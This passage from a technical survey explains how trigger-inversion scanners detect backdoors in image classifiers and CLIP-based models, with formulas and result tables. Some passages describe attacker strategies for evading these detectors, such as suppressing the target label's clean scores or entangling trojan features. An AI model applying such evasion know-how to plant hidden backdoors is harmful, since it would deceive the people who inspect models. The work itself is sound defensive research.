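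One-to-one triggers take far longer to find, because 1,000 classes form 999,000 pairs of source and target. At the same speed per search, finding one candidate for every pair would take about seven years. Some recent methods still work this way, including *DISTIL* (2025), which reconstructs triggers with an image-generating diffusion model and loops over every source-target pair it is given.

Searching every label fully can also be less accurate than searching selectively. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse kept optimising triggers for labels that were not the attack's target, and often found natural triggers small enough to be mistaken for planted ones.

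However, trying every label helps when the attacker has chosen many targets. Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, trojaned a ten-class model so that seven of its labels were targets, each with its own trigger. Looking for one label with an unusually small trigger may fail on such a model, because most of its labels have one. Their defence starts from a single image and searches for a separate trigger for each of the other nine labels. It then pastes each recovered trigger onto other images to check whether the model gives them all the same label. Since it judges each label separately, it can work even if every label is a target.

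### Concentrating on promising labels with K-Arm

Shen and colleagues named their scanner K-Arm after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too much money on the others. Each possible search is an arm. A model with $N$ classes has $N$ arms for triggers that work on all source classes and $N(N-1)$ for one-to-one triggers, or $N^2$ in total. With 25 classes, that is 625 arms.

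K-Arm works in rounds. In each round it optimises one arm until it finds a smaller trigger than before that still flips at least 99% of the images, or gives up after ten passes through them. It begins with two rounds on every arm. After that, it picks an arm at random 30% of the time, and otherwise picks the one with the highest score:

$$A=\frac{\lVert M_1\rVert_1-\lVert M\rVert_1}{T}+\frac{\beta}{\lVert M\rVert_1}.$$

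Here $M_1$ is the first mask that worked for this arm, $M$ is the current one, $T$ is the time spent on the arm so far, and $\beta$ is 100,000. The first term measures how fast the trigger has been shrinking, and the second is larger for smaller triggers. (The published formula has the first term with the opposite sign, which would favour triggers that shrink slowly, but the accompanying text describes the rule as given here.)

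Suppose that in 20 seconds the trigger for "speed limit" shrinks from 12,000 to 6,000 and the trigger for "yield" shrinks from 5,000 to 4,000. "Speed limit" scores $300+17=317$ and "yield" scores $50+25=75$, so K-Arm continues with "speed limit" even though its trigger is larger. If that trigger reaches 400 after 100 seconds in total, its score is $116+250=366$, with most of the score coming from the trigger's small size.

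The random choices give neglected arms another try, but this helps much less with many arms. In 100 rounds, a given arm has about a 70% chance of being picked at random at least once if there are 25 arms, but only about a 5% chance if there are 625.

K-Arm can discard unpromising arms before the search starts. It runs the model on clean images and keeps a label only if its raw score is among the top 25% of labels for at least 65% of the images. For one-to-one triggers, the threshold rises to 90% of the source class's images. The reasoning is that the poisoned training images still show their original objects, such as stop signs, under the target label, so the model learns to associate that label weakly with the features of other classes. On ImageNet models, this step cut the number of labels from 1,000 to 20.

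The most accurate version of K-Arm also checks each one-to-one trigger in reverse. If a small pattern turns cats into dogs because the classes are similar, another small pattern should turn dogs into cats. A planted trigger usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore divides the score for one direction by the score for the other and favours pairs whose scores differ greatly. Across the training models from TrojAI rounds 2, 3 and 4, this check raised average accuracy from 78% to 89% but doubled the average scanning time from 138 to 278 seconds.

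The table compares K-Arm, Neural Cleanse, and Wang and colleagues' shortcut of finishing only the most promising searches. The tests used models from the four TrojAI training sets, excluding models with filter triggers. Each cell gives the time per model and the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one. K-Arm used neither the label filter nor the reverse check in round 1.

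| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with early selection | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 624 s, 0.73 | 508 s, 0.72 | 276 s, 0.90 |
| 2 | over 30,000 s | 3,708 s, 0.54 | 341 s, 0.89 |
| 3 | over 30,000 s | 3,482 s, 0.61 | 291 s, 0.91 |
| 4 | over 30,000 s | 3,210 s, 0.55 | 204 s, 0.89 |

K-Arm's developers later reported that it cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that looks for suspicious neurons. In this table, the reduction compared with Neural Cleanse is smaller in round 1, at 56%, and about 99% in the other rounds.

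Selecting a target label early works badly because trigger size after the first few optimisation steps is a poor guide to the true target. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 trojaned models from each round and found that the true target label had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of them after the first two rounds of optimisation. The share eventually rose to about 90%, so K-Arm still misjudges the target in roughly one trojaned model in ten.

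An attacker can also try to get the target label discarded at the start by training the model to give that label low scores on clean images. In a test on ten small models, this reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger version reduced it to 40%. The attack also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 80.0% to 71.4%, and the stronger version lowered it to 65.5%.

### Pushing the image out of its own class

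Hu and colleagues avoid choosing a label at all. If $c^*$ is the model's prediction for the clean image $x$, their label-flipping loss is the probability that the model still gives to $c^*$ after the change:

$$L_{\text{flip}}=f_{c^*}\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\theta\big).$$

Lowering this loss pushes the prediction for a stop sign towards any label other than "stop". One search covers every possible target, but it may well end at a label unrelated to the trojan. Hu and colleagues warn that it may flip the prediction to the closest alternative label.

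The reason lies in how a classifier produces its probabilities. It first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For every class $k$ other than $c^*$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{flip}}}{\partial z_k}=-f_{c^*}f_k.$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes hardest on the score of whichever alternative is already most probable. Suppose the model gives the clean sign a probability of 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "yield" and 0.002 for "speed limit", which is the attacker's target. The slope is −0.063 for the "yield" score and −0.0018 for the "speed limit" score, so the push towards "yield" is 35 times as strong. As "yield" becomes more probable, its share of the push grows. Once the probability of "stop" falls to 0.01, all the slopes are close to zero and the search has almost nothing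 to gain by switching to another label.

The search can still reach the target if the pixels affect the "speed limit" score much more strongly than the "yield" score. A planted trigger has this effect when most of it is present, but a random starting pattern may contain too little of it for the gradient to move the search toward the target.

The evidence is mixed on how often an untargeted search ends at the target label. K-Arm's label filter works because the target label tends to score fairly high on clean images, which should make it easier to reach. But a label can be in the top quarter without being the nearest, and in the 2026 study of alternative triggers, untargeted searches seldom ended at the target.

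### Other searches without a target label

Using many images at once can help steer the search without naming a label. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, look for a patch that makes the model give every image the same prediction, whatever that prediction is. With $x_i'$ for image $i$ with the patch applied, the main part of their loss is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert f(x_i')-f(x_j')\rVert_2,$$

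and a penalty on the patch's opacity keeps it small. A patch that sends stop signs to "yield" and yield signs to "stop" flips both predictions but leaves this loss high. The true trigger brings it close to zero, because all the images end up at "speed limit".

The number of searches doesn't depend on the number of classes. Scanning ten trojaned traffic-sign models with 43 classes took about 2 hours, compared with more than 9 for Neural Cleanse. The method also separated 50 trojaned models from 50 clean ones without error on each of two datasets, although all the models were small and all the triggers were square patches.

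This approach relies on the trigger working on every class. If it flips only stop signs, the predictions for a mixed set of images will never agree. Using only stop signs doesn't solve the problem, because the model already gives them all the same prediction before the search starts.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, use another method that doesn't require the target label. They first look for the internal features that the model needs to classify clean images correctly. They do this by finding a mask that splits the features so that the model predicts correctly from the selected ones and wrongly from the rest. They then train a network to alter images so that the selected features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. This alteration should activate the backdoor, which presumably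 uses the other features.

*BAN* (2024) points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask, so the search can select every feature. The selected features then classify the clean images correctly, but no features are left in which to look for the backdoor. In that case the method hasn't separated the backdoor from ordinary behaviour, and not having to choose a label doesn't help.

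### Why repeated attempts help

If one search has a 0.3 chance of finding the trigger, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent searches finds it is

$$1-(1-0.3)^k,$$

which is 0.51 for two searches and 0.66 for three. The inspector could make the attempts differ simply by starting each from a different random pattern.

But such restarts may be far from independent. A success rate of 0.3 across many models could mean that each search has a 30% chance on every model, or that the search always succeeds on 30% of the models and always fails on the rest. In the second case, three searches succeed no more often than one. An untargeted search could easily behave like this, because the class nearest to a given stop sign is the same on every restart.

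Ruling out repeats helps most when searches usually end at the same wrong label. If a search ends at "yield" 80% of the time, at "no entry" 15% of the time and at the target 5% of the time, three independent searches have only a 0.14 probability of reaching the target, but three searches that must end at different labels are certain to reach it. If a search is equally likely to end at any of 24 labels, including the target, ruling out repeats only raises the probability from 0.120 to 0.125.

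Random restarts produce different patterns. Harikumar and colleagues ran their search from 50 starting points on each of ten models with planted triggers of 2 by 2 pixels. The recovered patches usually formed four to six clusters per model, all about equally effective, and only some resembled the planted trigger. The closest patch for each model had an average root-mean-square error of 0.17 relative to the planted one, on colour values from 0 to 1. The researchers call these patches almost identical to the originals, but this seems generous, since the best of 50 random patches would typically have an error of about 0.25.

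### The diversity loss

Hu and colleagues run three searches on each image, one after another. In search $i$, the diversity loss compares the current masked pattern with those from all the earlier searches:

$$L_{\text{div}}(m,\theta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lVert m\odot\theta-m_j\odot\theta_j\rVert_2.$$

The L2 norm here is the straight-line distance between the two patterns, taken over all their colour values. Because of the minus sign, a greater distance means a lower loss. The first search has nothing to compare with, so its diversity loss is zero. The second moves away from the first candidate, and the third moves away from both. The total loss is

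$$L=L_{\text{flip}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{div}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{topo}}+R(m),$$

with $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$.

If the first search on a stop sign returns a patch that makes the classifier label it "yield", the next search has to find a different patch. Hu and colleagues illustrate the intended result with a drawing in which two candidates lead to the wrong classes and the third reaches the target. Their experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from the diversity loss, because the version they tested without it also ran one search instead of three.

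### What distance in pixels rewards

The diversity loss rewards greater distance up to the maximum that the image's size and colour range allow. Suppose the first candidate is a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels and white has a value of 1 in each colour channel. A second white patch of the same size elsewhere in the image is at a distance of $\sqrt{150}$, or 12.2, from the first. Enlarging the second patch to 10 by 10 pixels increases the distance to 19.4. Painting the whole 224-by-224 image white increases it to 388.

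The other terms are too small to offset such numbers. The label-flipping loss never exceeds 1. For a mask that covers the whole image, the size and spread penalty $R(m)$ is about 1.6, and the topological loss is zero because the mask is in one piece. If colours range from 0 to 1, the formula taken literally would make an all-white image the best second candidate. The recovered triggers that Hu and colleagues show are compact, so their search must either stop well before the minimum or scale the distances in a way the formula doesn't show.

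The same imbalance appears in the gradients. For the second 5-by-5 patch, the diversity loss pushes up the mask value of each white pixel with a gradient of about 0.24. The size penalty, which is the part of $R(m)$ that penalises the average mask value, pushes it down with a gradient of about 0.00002. The inspector would need a much smaller $\lambda_1$ for the size penalty to affect these pixels.

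Colour matters too. A bright pixel adds more distance than a dull one, so the loss favours saturated patterns. A black pixel adds nothing, since its colour values are zero whether or not the mask covers it. If the first candidate is a black square, a second black square has a distance of zero from it wherever it is. The loss then gives the search no reason to move a black sticker to a new place. (If the colour values are shifted so that zero is grey, the same problem affects grey patches.)

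The distance between two patterns' pixel values is also a poor guide to how differently they affect the model. If a 5-by-5 checkerboard of black and white pixels is shifted by one pixel, each white pixel lands where a black one was or outside the old patch. The distance between the original and the shifted version is then 8.8, the same as if the checkerboard had moved to the opposite corner. A model trained to respond to the trigger anywhere on the sign would probably treat all three patches alike, so the inspector would have three candidates that are far apart by this measure but fool the model in the same way.

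The loss also doesn't require a new label. A patch in the left corner and a patch in the right corner may both turn the stop sign into "yield". A more direct approach would be to minimise the total probability of all the labels seen so far. After a search that ended at "yield", the next would minimise $f_{\text{stop}}+f_{\text{yield}}$ and have to end at a different label. Each search would need no more computation, though in a model with many classes it could take many searches to reach the target. For colour filters, Hu and colleagues do use a measure closer to the effect, comparing how two filters change a sample of colours.

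### Learning a whole distribution of triggers

Instead of collecting a few candidates one by one, Qiao and colleagues train a generator network that turns random numbers into triggers and rewards it for covering as many working triggers as possible. For a generator $G$, random input $z$ and an assumed target label, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \beta-F(G(z))\big)-\alpha\,\hat I.$$

$F$ is the probability that the model gives to the target label when the trigger is on an image. The first term is zero once this probability reaches the threshold $\beta$, so making the trigger any stronger brings no benefit. The second term rewards variety using $\hat I$, an estimate of the entropy of the generated triggers. Entropy is high when the triggers spread evenly over many possibilities. It is hard to calculate directly for patterns with many pixels, so a second network learns to estimate it from how much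 information each trigger carries about the random numbers that produced it.

Entropy and average distance can favour different sets of triggers. Suppose each trigger is a single grey-scale pixel. If half the candidates are black and half are white, the average distance between two of them is 0.5. If they are spread evenly from black to white, the average distance falls to a third, but the entropy is much higher. Rewarding distance therefore pushes candidates to the extremes, while rewarding entropy also spreads them across the shades in between.

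With the weight $\alpha$ set to 0, the generator produced only a few distinct triggers, while at $\alpha=10$ the triggers spread so widely that many no longer worked. Qiao and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.1$ and trained separate generators with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The lower thresholds gave broader sets of triggers, which mostly contained the sets found at higher thresholds.

In the earlier comparison of attack success rates after retraining, triggers sampled from a generator's distribution were more useful for repairing a model than a single recovered trigger. The researchers ran the ordinary search ten times per model and retrained on each result separately. They didn't retrain on all ten together, which would have shown whether a generator is better than a handful of random restarts.

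The method also requires more from the inspector. Qiao and colleagues repeat it for every label, assume that the inspector knows the trigger's approximate size, and use 8,000 clean images to train the generator and retrain the model. DeepInspect's generator needs no clean images, but its loss does not reward variety. Hu and colleagues' method, which runs three searches on a single image, covers far fewer triggers but needs only a few clean images.

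### How many searches Hu and colleagues actually run

The main text and appendix of the paper by Hu and colleagues give different numbers of candidates. In the main text, the search doesn't specify a target label, and all experiments use three candidates for each image and model. In the appendix, the method generates a set of candidates for each of the model's $K$ output classes, with two patch candidates and eight filter candidates per class in the TrojAI experiments.

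For a model with 25 classes, the appendix's figures give 50 patch candidates and 200 filter candidates. Three patch candidates per class, rather than two, would give 75. The difference matters because the paper reports different results for the two settings on models from TrojAI round 4.

"For each output class" could mean that the search targets each class in turn. The search would then have a target label, and the diversity loss would serve only to find different patterns for that label. The phrase could also mean that the inspector takes clean images from each class and looks for a trigger that changes their predicted label. This reading fits the rest of the paper better, because the appendix uses the same untargeted label-flipping loss for filters and never introduces a targeted one.

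The second reading also suits one-to-one triggers, since at least one of the images will come from the source class. But the number of searches then grows with the number of classes. A model with 1,000 classes and three candidates per class would need 3,000 searches. Trying every target label for a trigger that works on all classes would take just as many. The untargeted search would therefore save effort only against one-to-one triggers, where trying every pair of source and target classes with three candidates each would take almost three million searches.

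## Searching for triggers that are not compact patches

Colour filters, warps and faint overlays change nearly every pixel in an image, so they violate the assumption that a trigger is small and in one piece. Hu and colleagues keep that assumption for patches and run a separate search for filters. Later methods instead make assumptions about the model's internal features, where a sticker and a filter may have similar effects.

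### What the mask and pattern cannot express

The mask formula can express a faint overlay, but the size penalty discourages the search from finding one. Blending in a picture at 15% strength requires a mask value of 0.15 at every pixel. In a 224-by-224 image, this mask has an L1 norm of about 7,500, compared with 25 for a solid 5-by-5-pixel patch.

A colour filter doesn't fit the formula, because a pixel's new colour depends on its old one. A filter that swaps red and blue turns a red sign blue and a blue sign red. The pattern has only one colour for each position, so it can't produce both changes. A warp doesn't fit either, because each pixel takes its new colour from a point nearby. The change is therefore large along the edge of a sign and close to zero in clear sky.

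A patch search may pass a model as clean when its trigger is not a compact patch. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) ran the K-Arm scanner on models trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 trojaned models for each kind of trigger. K-Arm detected all 20 models with a patch trigger, 9 with a warp and none with a filter.

### A small network for colour filters

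Hu and colleagues replace the mask and pattern with a small neural network $E$ that recolours one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's colour and its position $(i,j)$, and its output is the new colour:

$$(\hat r,\hat g,\hat b)=E(r,g,b,i,j).$$

The network has 16 hidden units. If these form a single layer, the search adjusts only 147 numbers, compared with about 200,000 for a mask and pattern on a 224-by-224 image. This small size acts as a prior, because the network can tint the whole image or darken the corners but can't draw anything detailed. It can't produce a warp either, because its input doesn't include neighbouring pixels.

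The loss is

$$f_{c^*}\big(E(x)\big)+0.05\,L_{\text{div}}+0.0001\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

where $E(x)$ is the filtered image, $c^*$ is the model's original prediction and $w$ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the same label-flipping loss as for patches, and the last favours simple colour changes.

The diversity term measures how differently two filters behave by applying both to the same 16 random combinations of colour and position. Each filter produces 16 new colours, or 48 numbers, and a greater distance between the two lists lowers the loss.

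This diversity term is better balanced against the label-flipping loss than the one for patches. If colours range from 0 to 1, two lists of 48 numbers can be at most 6.9 apart, which changes the total loss by at most 0.35. The label-flipping loss ranges from 0 to 1, so neither term dominates when there is only one earlier filter to compare. The eighth and last search has seven earlier filters to compare, so the diversity term could in principle reach 2.4.

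Nothing in the loss keeps the filtered image similar to the original. The penalty on the weights is lowest when they are all zero, and the network then outputs the same colour at every pixel. This "filter" would flip a clean model's prediction too, because a blank image contains no stop sign. The search may never reach this extreme, since the penalty is weak and each search runs for only ten steps. But a strong tint can also hide what is on a sign, so a flipped label is weak evidence of a trojan.

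Hu and colleagues therefore pass the 48 numbers to their trojan-detection network, along with the two losses. The filters in the TrojAI models come from a set of five, so a network trained on those models could learn to recognise those five, which wouldn't help it detect other attacks. The paper gives no separate score for models with filter triggers, so it is unclear how much the filter search contributes.

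### Trojan features on a hyperplane

Every new kind of trigger would need its own search under this approach. Wang, Mei and colleagues avoid this by looking for a property that different triggers share. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns an image into a list of features, and the second, $B$, turns those features into class probabilities.

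A trigger that works on every image must produce the target label regardless of what else the image shows. FeatureRE assumes that the trigger does this by setting a small group of features to nearly fixed values, which determine the prediction whatever the other features are. If there were only three features, for example, the trigger might always set the third to 5. The features of triggered images would then lie on a plane, with only the first two free to vary. In a space with many dimensions, such a flat surface is called a hyperplane.

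Before building the method, the researchers trojaned models with six different attacks and identified the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each trojan. Most triggered images produced similar activity in those neurons, while clean images did not.

FeatureRE searches for the group of features with a mask and a pattern, but applies them to features instead of pixels. If $u$ is the feature mask and $s$ the feature pattern, the search minimises the classification loss for target label $t$,

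$$-\log B_t\big((1-u)\odot A(x)+u\odot s\big).$$

On its own, this could produce feature values that no real image has. FeatureRE therefore trains an image-to-image network $F$ at the same time, and sets $s$ to the average features of the altered images $F(x)$. Since $F$ can learn a patch, a tint or a warp, the inspector doesn't have to choose between them. Three limits keep the search from finding something trivial:

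- the altered images must stay close to the originals, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 on preprocessed pixel values;
- the masked features must have nearly the same values in all the altered images;
- the mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

FeatureRE reports a trojan if inserting the recovered pattern into the model's features makes the model assign the target label to more than 80% of images. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 models that each method correctly classified as clean or trojaned. Each row covers 20 clean and 20 trojaned models, so a method that labeled every model clean would score 50%.

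| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 83% | 60% | 50% | 93% |
| Warp | 78% | 73% | 73% | 93% |
| Different for each image | 58% | 55% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm is slightly better on patches, but FeatureRE is far more consistent. FeatureRE needs only ten clean images per class, though its accuracy drops sharply with fewer.

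The recovered features can also help repair the classifier. Reversing the sign of the masked features cut the average attack success rate on filters, warps and image-specific triggers from 96.76% to 0.26%, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

An attacker can try to break the assumption by training the model so that the trojan's features depend on the others. This reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the ASR from almost 100% to 93.7%. The researchers argue that a trojan without the separation will always be weaker in this way, but a single attack is limited evidence for such a general claim.

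A more basic difficulty is that clean models may have similar groups of features. The features that identify a stop sign might also, at the right values, make the model predict "stop" regardless of everything else. The limit on how much $F$ may change the image has to exclude these cases. When the researchers loosened the limit from 0.15 to 0.35, FeatureRE wrongly flagged 3 of 20 clean models instead of 1. At 0.05, it flagged no clean models but missed 2 of the 20 trojaned ones.

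### Learning the space in which the trigger is simple

*UNICORN*, by some of the same researchers, keeps the mask and pattern but also searches for the image representation to apply them to. A trigger that is complicated in one representation may be a simple substitution in another. For example, if an image is represented by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue levels, a uniform tint amounts to replacing every hue with the same value.

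If $\phi$ converts an image into the other space and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, the altered image is

$$x'=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot\theta\big).$$

When $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary Neural Cleanse formula. The inspector doesn't know which space the attacker used, so *UNICORN* trains one neural network as $\phi$ and another as $\phi^{-1}$ while searching for the mask and pattern. Converting an image to the new space and back must nearly restore the original, the mask must be small in the new space, and the altered image must look similar to the clean one.

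Two neural networks can learn a wide range of transformations, including ones that would fool a clean model. *UNICORN* therefore adds a test of whether the trigger's features dominate the others. It takes 10% of the features from an image with the recovered trigger and the other 90% from a different, clean image, then requires the model to predict the target label from the mixture. The test relies on an assumption close to FeatureRE's, and has the same weakness if a clean class also has dominant features.

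Across eight attacks and nine models, the recovered triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.60%. The attacks included a patch, an overlay, three Instagram-style filters, a warp and a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels, so one search can find working triggers of very different kinds. To tell trojaned models from clean ones, the search must also rarely find a working trigger in a clean model, which this average doesn't measure.

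### Setting aside the features that clean images need

BTI-DBF, the target-free method of Xu and colleagues, separates the features that ordinary classification needs and looks for the backdoor in the rest. In the notation used for FeatureRE, the first step looks for a feature mask $u$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(u\odot A(x)\big)-\ell\big((1-u)\odot A(x)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss for the correct label of a clean image.

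*BAN* points out that the search can fail by producing a mask that selects every feature, and clean images do little to prevent this. The backdoor's features are probably almost inactive on clean images, so moving them from one side of the split to the other barely affects either loss. Clean images can be used to identify the features that ordinary classification needs, but not which of the remaining features an attacker has used.

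BTI-DBF makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, so in principle it should recover an overlay as easily as a patch. *REFINE* (2025) tested both on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF recovered the patch well, but the pattern it recovered for a blended overlay differed significantly from the planted one. As a result, a network trained to remove the recovered pattern from images did poorly at removing the planted one. *REFINE* proposes a defence that doesn't use inversion, so its choice of example may be biased against inversion.

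### Penalising resemblance to the target class

None of these methods directly prevents a search from succeeding by imitating the target class. To make a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the search can reproduce the features of real speed-limit signs. This works on clean models too, and works best when the target class has strong, distinctive features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) introduces a penalty for this imitation that can be added to existing searches.

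The paper motivates the idea with a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. Suppose there are three features, an ordinary class has weights $(3,0,0)$, and the attacker's target class has weights $(2,0,1.5)$. The target's 2 comes from its real images and its 1.5 from the trigger. The highest possible score for an input of length 1 is the length of the weight vector, which is 3 for the ordinary class and 2.5 for the target. A detector that looks for an unusually high score would therefore flag the ordinary class instead of the target.

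Now suppose the search is not allowed to use the first feature, which real images of both classes rely on. The ordinary class can then reach only 0, while the target still reaches 1.5. Features are less cleanly separated in a deep network, so the method penalizes the use of features that real images rely on instead of forbidding it.

It first learns a feature mask $v_t$ for each class $t$, using the same formula as BTI-DBF but only that class's clean images. For a candidate image $z$, the penalty is

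$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle A(z),\,v_t\odot A(x)\rangle}{\lVert A(z)\rVert\,\lVert v_t\odot A(x)\rVert}\right).$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of clean images of class $t$, and $A$ again gives the features at the last convolutional layer. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The penalty is the average similarity between the candidate's features and the features that make real images of the target class recognisable. Negative similarities count as zero, so the search gains nothing by making the candidate's features point away from those of the target class.

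With Neural Cleanse, the candidate is a clean image with the mask and pattern applied. The search adds $\lambda C_t$ for each candidate to its usual loss, with $\lambda=0.01$, and still evaluates each label by the size of its mask. The added term penalizes a patch that paints the number of a speed-limit sign, but should penalize an orange polygon much less.

Nothing limits the size of $v_t$, so *BAN*'s objection to BTI-DBF also applies here. The missing limit probably does less harm in this case, because a mask that selects every feature would still measure how much a candidate resembles the target class, which is the penalty's purpose.

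### Tests at low poisoning rates

Yang and colleagues trained ten clean models for each of three datasets, and ten trojaned models for each attack. They ran each detector on each model with five random seeds, which gives 50 runs per result. They poisoned as few training images as they could while keeping the attack success rate around 90%, since a weakly learned trojan is harder to find. A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target label.

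The table gives the percentage of correct runs on CIFAR-10 for triggers that work on all classes. It includes MM-BD, an existing detector that requires no assumptions about the trigger. MM-BD searches for an input that raises one class's raw score as far as possible above the next highest, without starting from a particular image.

| Models (share of training images poisoned) | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with penalty | MM-BD | MM-BD with penalty |
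|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52 | 0 | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| Patch (0.1%) | 54 | 72 | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Faint chessboard (0.5%) | 52 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One pixel (0.5%) | 38 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended patch (5%) | 76 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Warp (5%) | 56 | 34 | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Different for each image (5%) | 34 | 32 | 44 | 74 | 76 | 84 |
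| Poisoned images keep their correct labels (5%) | 74 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 76 |
| Fewer colour levels (1%) | 40 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |

The penalty roughly doubled Neural Cleanse's detection rate on warps, from 26% to 54%, although the search still used a mask and a pattern. This suggests that Neural Cleanse struggles with warps partly because the patterns it finds for competing labels imitate those labels' own classes, and partly because it assumes a patch. The penalty hardly helped when the attacker had left the labels correct.

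UNICORN detected 54% of the models with a patch trigger, compared with the 95% its developers reported when 5% of the training images were poisoned. BTI-DBF's detection rate fell from 100% to 72%. The developers' tests used different models, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole difference. UNICORN also flagged 48% of the clean models, so an alarm from it is almost no evidence that a model is trojaned. The alarm does carry some information about the target label, since a method that flagged half of all models and named one of the ten labels at random would be right in only about 5% of runs.

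The patch result also suggests that a more general search finds fewer patch triggers than one designed for them. Neural Cleanse, which assumes a small patch, found 90% of them, while UNICORN, which can represent almost any trigger, found just over half.

BTI-DBF outputs a target label for every model, so it classifies every model as trojaned. Yang and colleagues added a threshold so that it could classify some models as clean, but with the lenient threshold used in the table, it still flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model. A strict threshold reduced the false alarm rate to 60%, but also reduced the detection rate for patches to 12%.

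False alarms on clean models varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with penalty | MM-BD | MM-BD with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 28% | 30% | 14% | 4% |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | 38% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | 90% | 72% | 22% | 12% |

The penalty reduced false alarms in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the rate rose from 28% to 30%, a difference of one run out of 50. Each dataset had only ten clean models, and the five runs on each model are not independent, so one unusual model could account for a ten-point difference. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse detected every patch trigger, but it also raised false alarms on 90% of clean models, so its detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell trojaned models from clean ones.

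Triggers with a single source class remained difficult to detect. BTI-DBF detected the most one-to-one warps on CIFAR-10, at 24%, but it also flagged every clean model. Yang and colleagues also designed a harder attack. Neural Cleanse detected 48% of its one-to-one patch triggers, down from 94% for the ordinary attack. With the penalty, Neural Cleanse detected 66%, down from 90%.

Higher poisoning rates made detection much easier. With 10% of the training images poisoned, MM-BD detected between 88% and 100% of the models in the four hardest rows of the table with the penalty, and between 66% and 98% without the penalty.

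The penalty assumes that a trigger's features differ from those of the target class. In the researchers' measurements, the similarity between images with patch triggers and the target class was 0.32, compared with 0.56 between clean images of that class. For the trigger that reduces colour levels, the figures were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.73. MM-BD with the penalty also detected this trigger least often.

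An attacker could try to exploit this by making the trigger resemble the target class. Yang and colleagues tested a trigger made from pieces of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target, and still detected at least 90% of the models. They did worse against an existing attack that trains the model to give triggered and clean images indistinguishable features. MM-BD alone detected none of those models, and adding the penalty raised the detection rate to 40%.

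### Image classifiers based on CLIP

CLIP is a model from OpenAI that represents images and phrases in the same space. It classifies an image by finding the most similar phrase, such as "a photo of a stop sign". A company can adapt it cheaply by paying a provider to train a small extra network, which adjusts the phrases for each image and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged. A dishonest provider can hide a trojan in that network.

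Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search for such trojans with a limit on how much each pixel may change, and no mask. For each candidate label $t$, they look for one perturbation $\delta$ that works on many images:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[z_t(x_i+\delta)-\max_{k\neq t}z_k(x_i+\delta)\Big],\qquad |\delta|\le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$, so the search tries to raise the target class's score above the highest score of any other class. After each step, it limits every value of $\delta$ to a change of at most 4 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The perturbation can cover the whole image but must be nearly invisible, unlike a sticker. The search needs 1,000 unlabelled images, which don't have to show any of the model's classes, and takes about 32 steps per label.

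The limit on pixel change helps because it stops the search from succeeding on ordinary labels. On one of the ten datasets, Neural Cleanse found a trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% for the tested label in both clean and trojaned models. With the limit, the ASR for that label was 7.5% in the clean model and between 73% and 99% in the trojaned ones. CLIP-Inspector then applies an outlier test to each label's ASR and loss.

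Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four trojaned for each dataset. CLIP-Inspector judged 47 correctly. Labeling every model trojaned would get 40 right, so the AUC is more informative. It was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for the maskless search of Tao and colleagues. CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 labels in under an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours and Tao and colleagues' search took eight.

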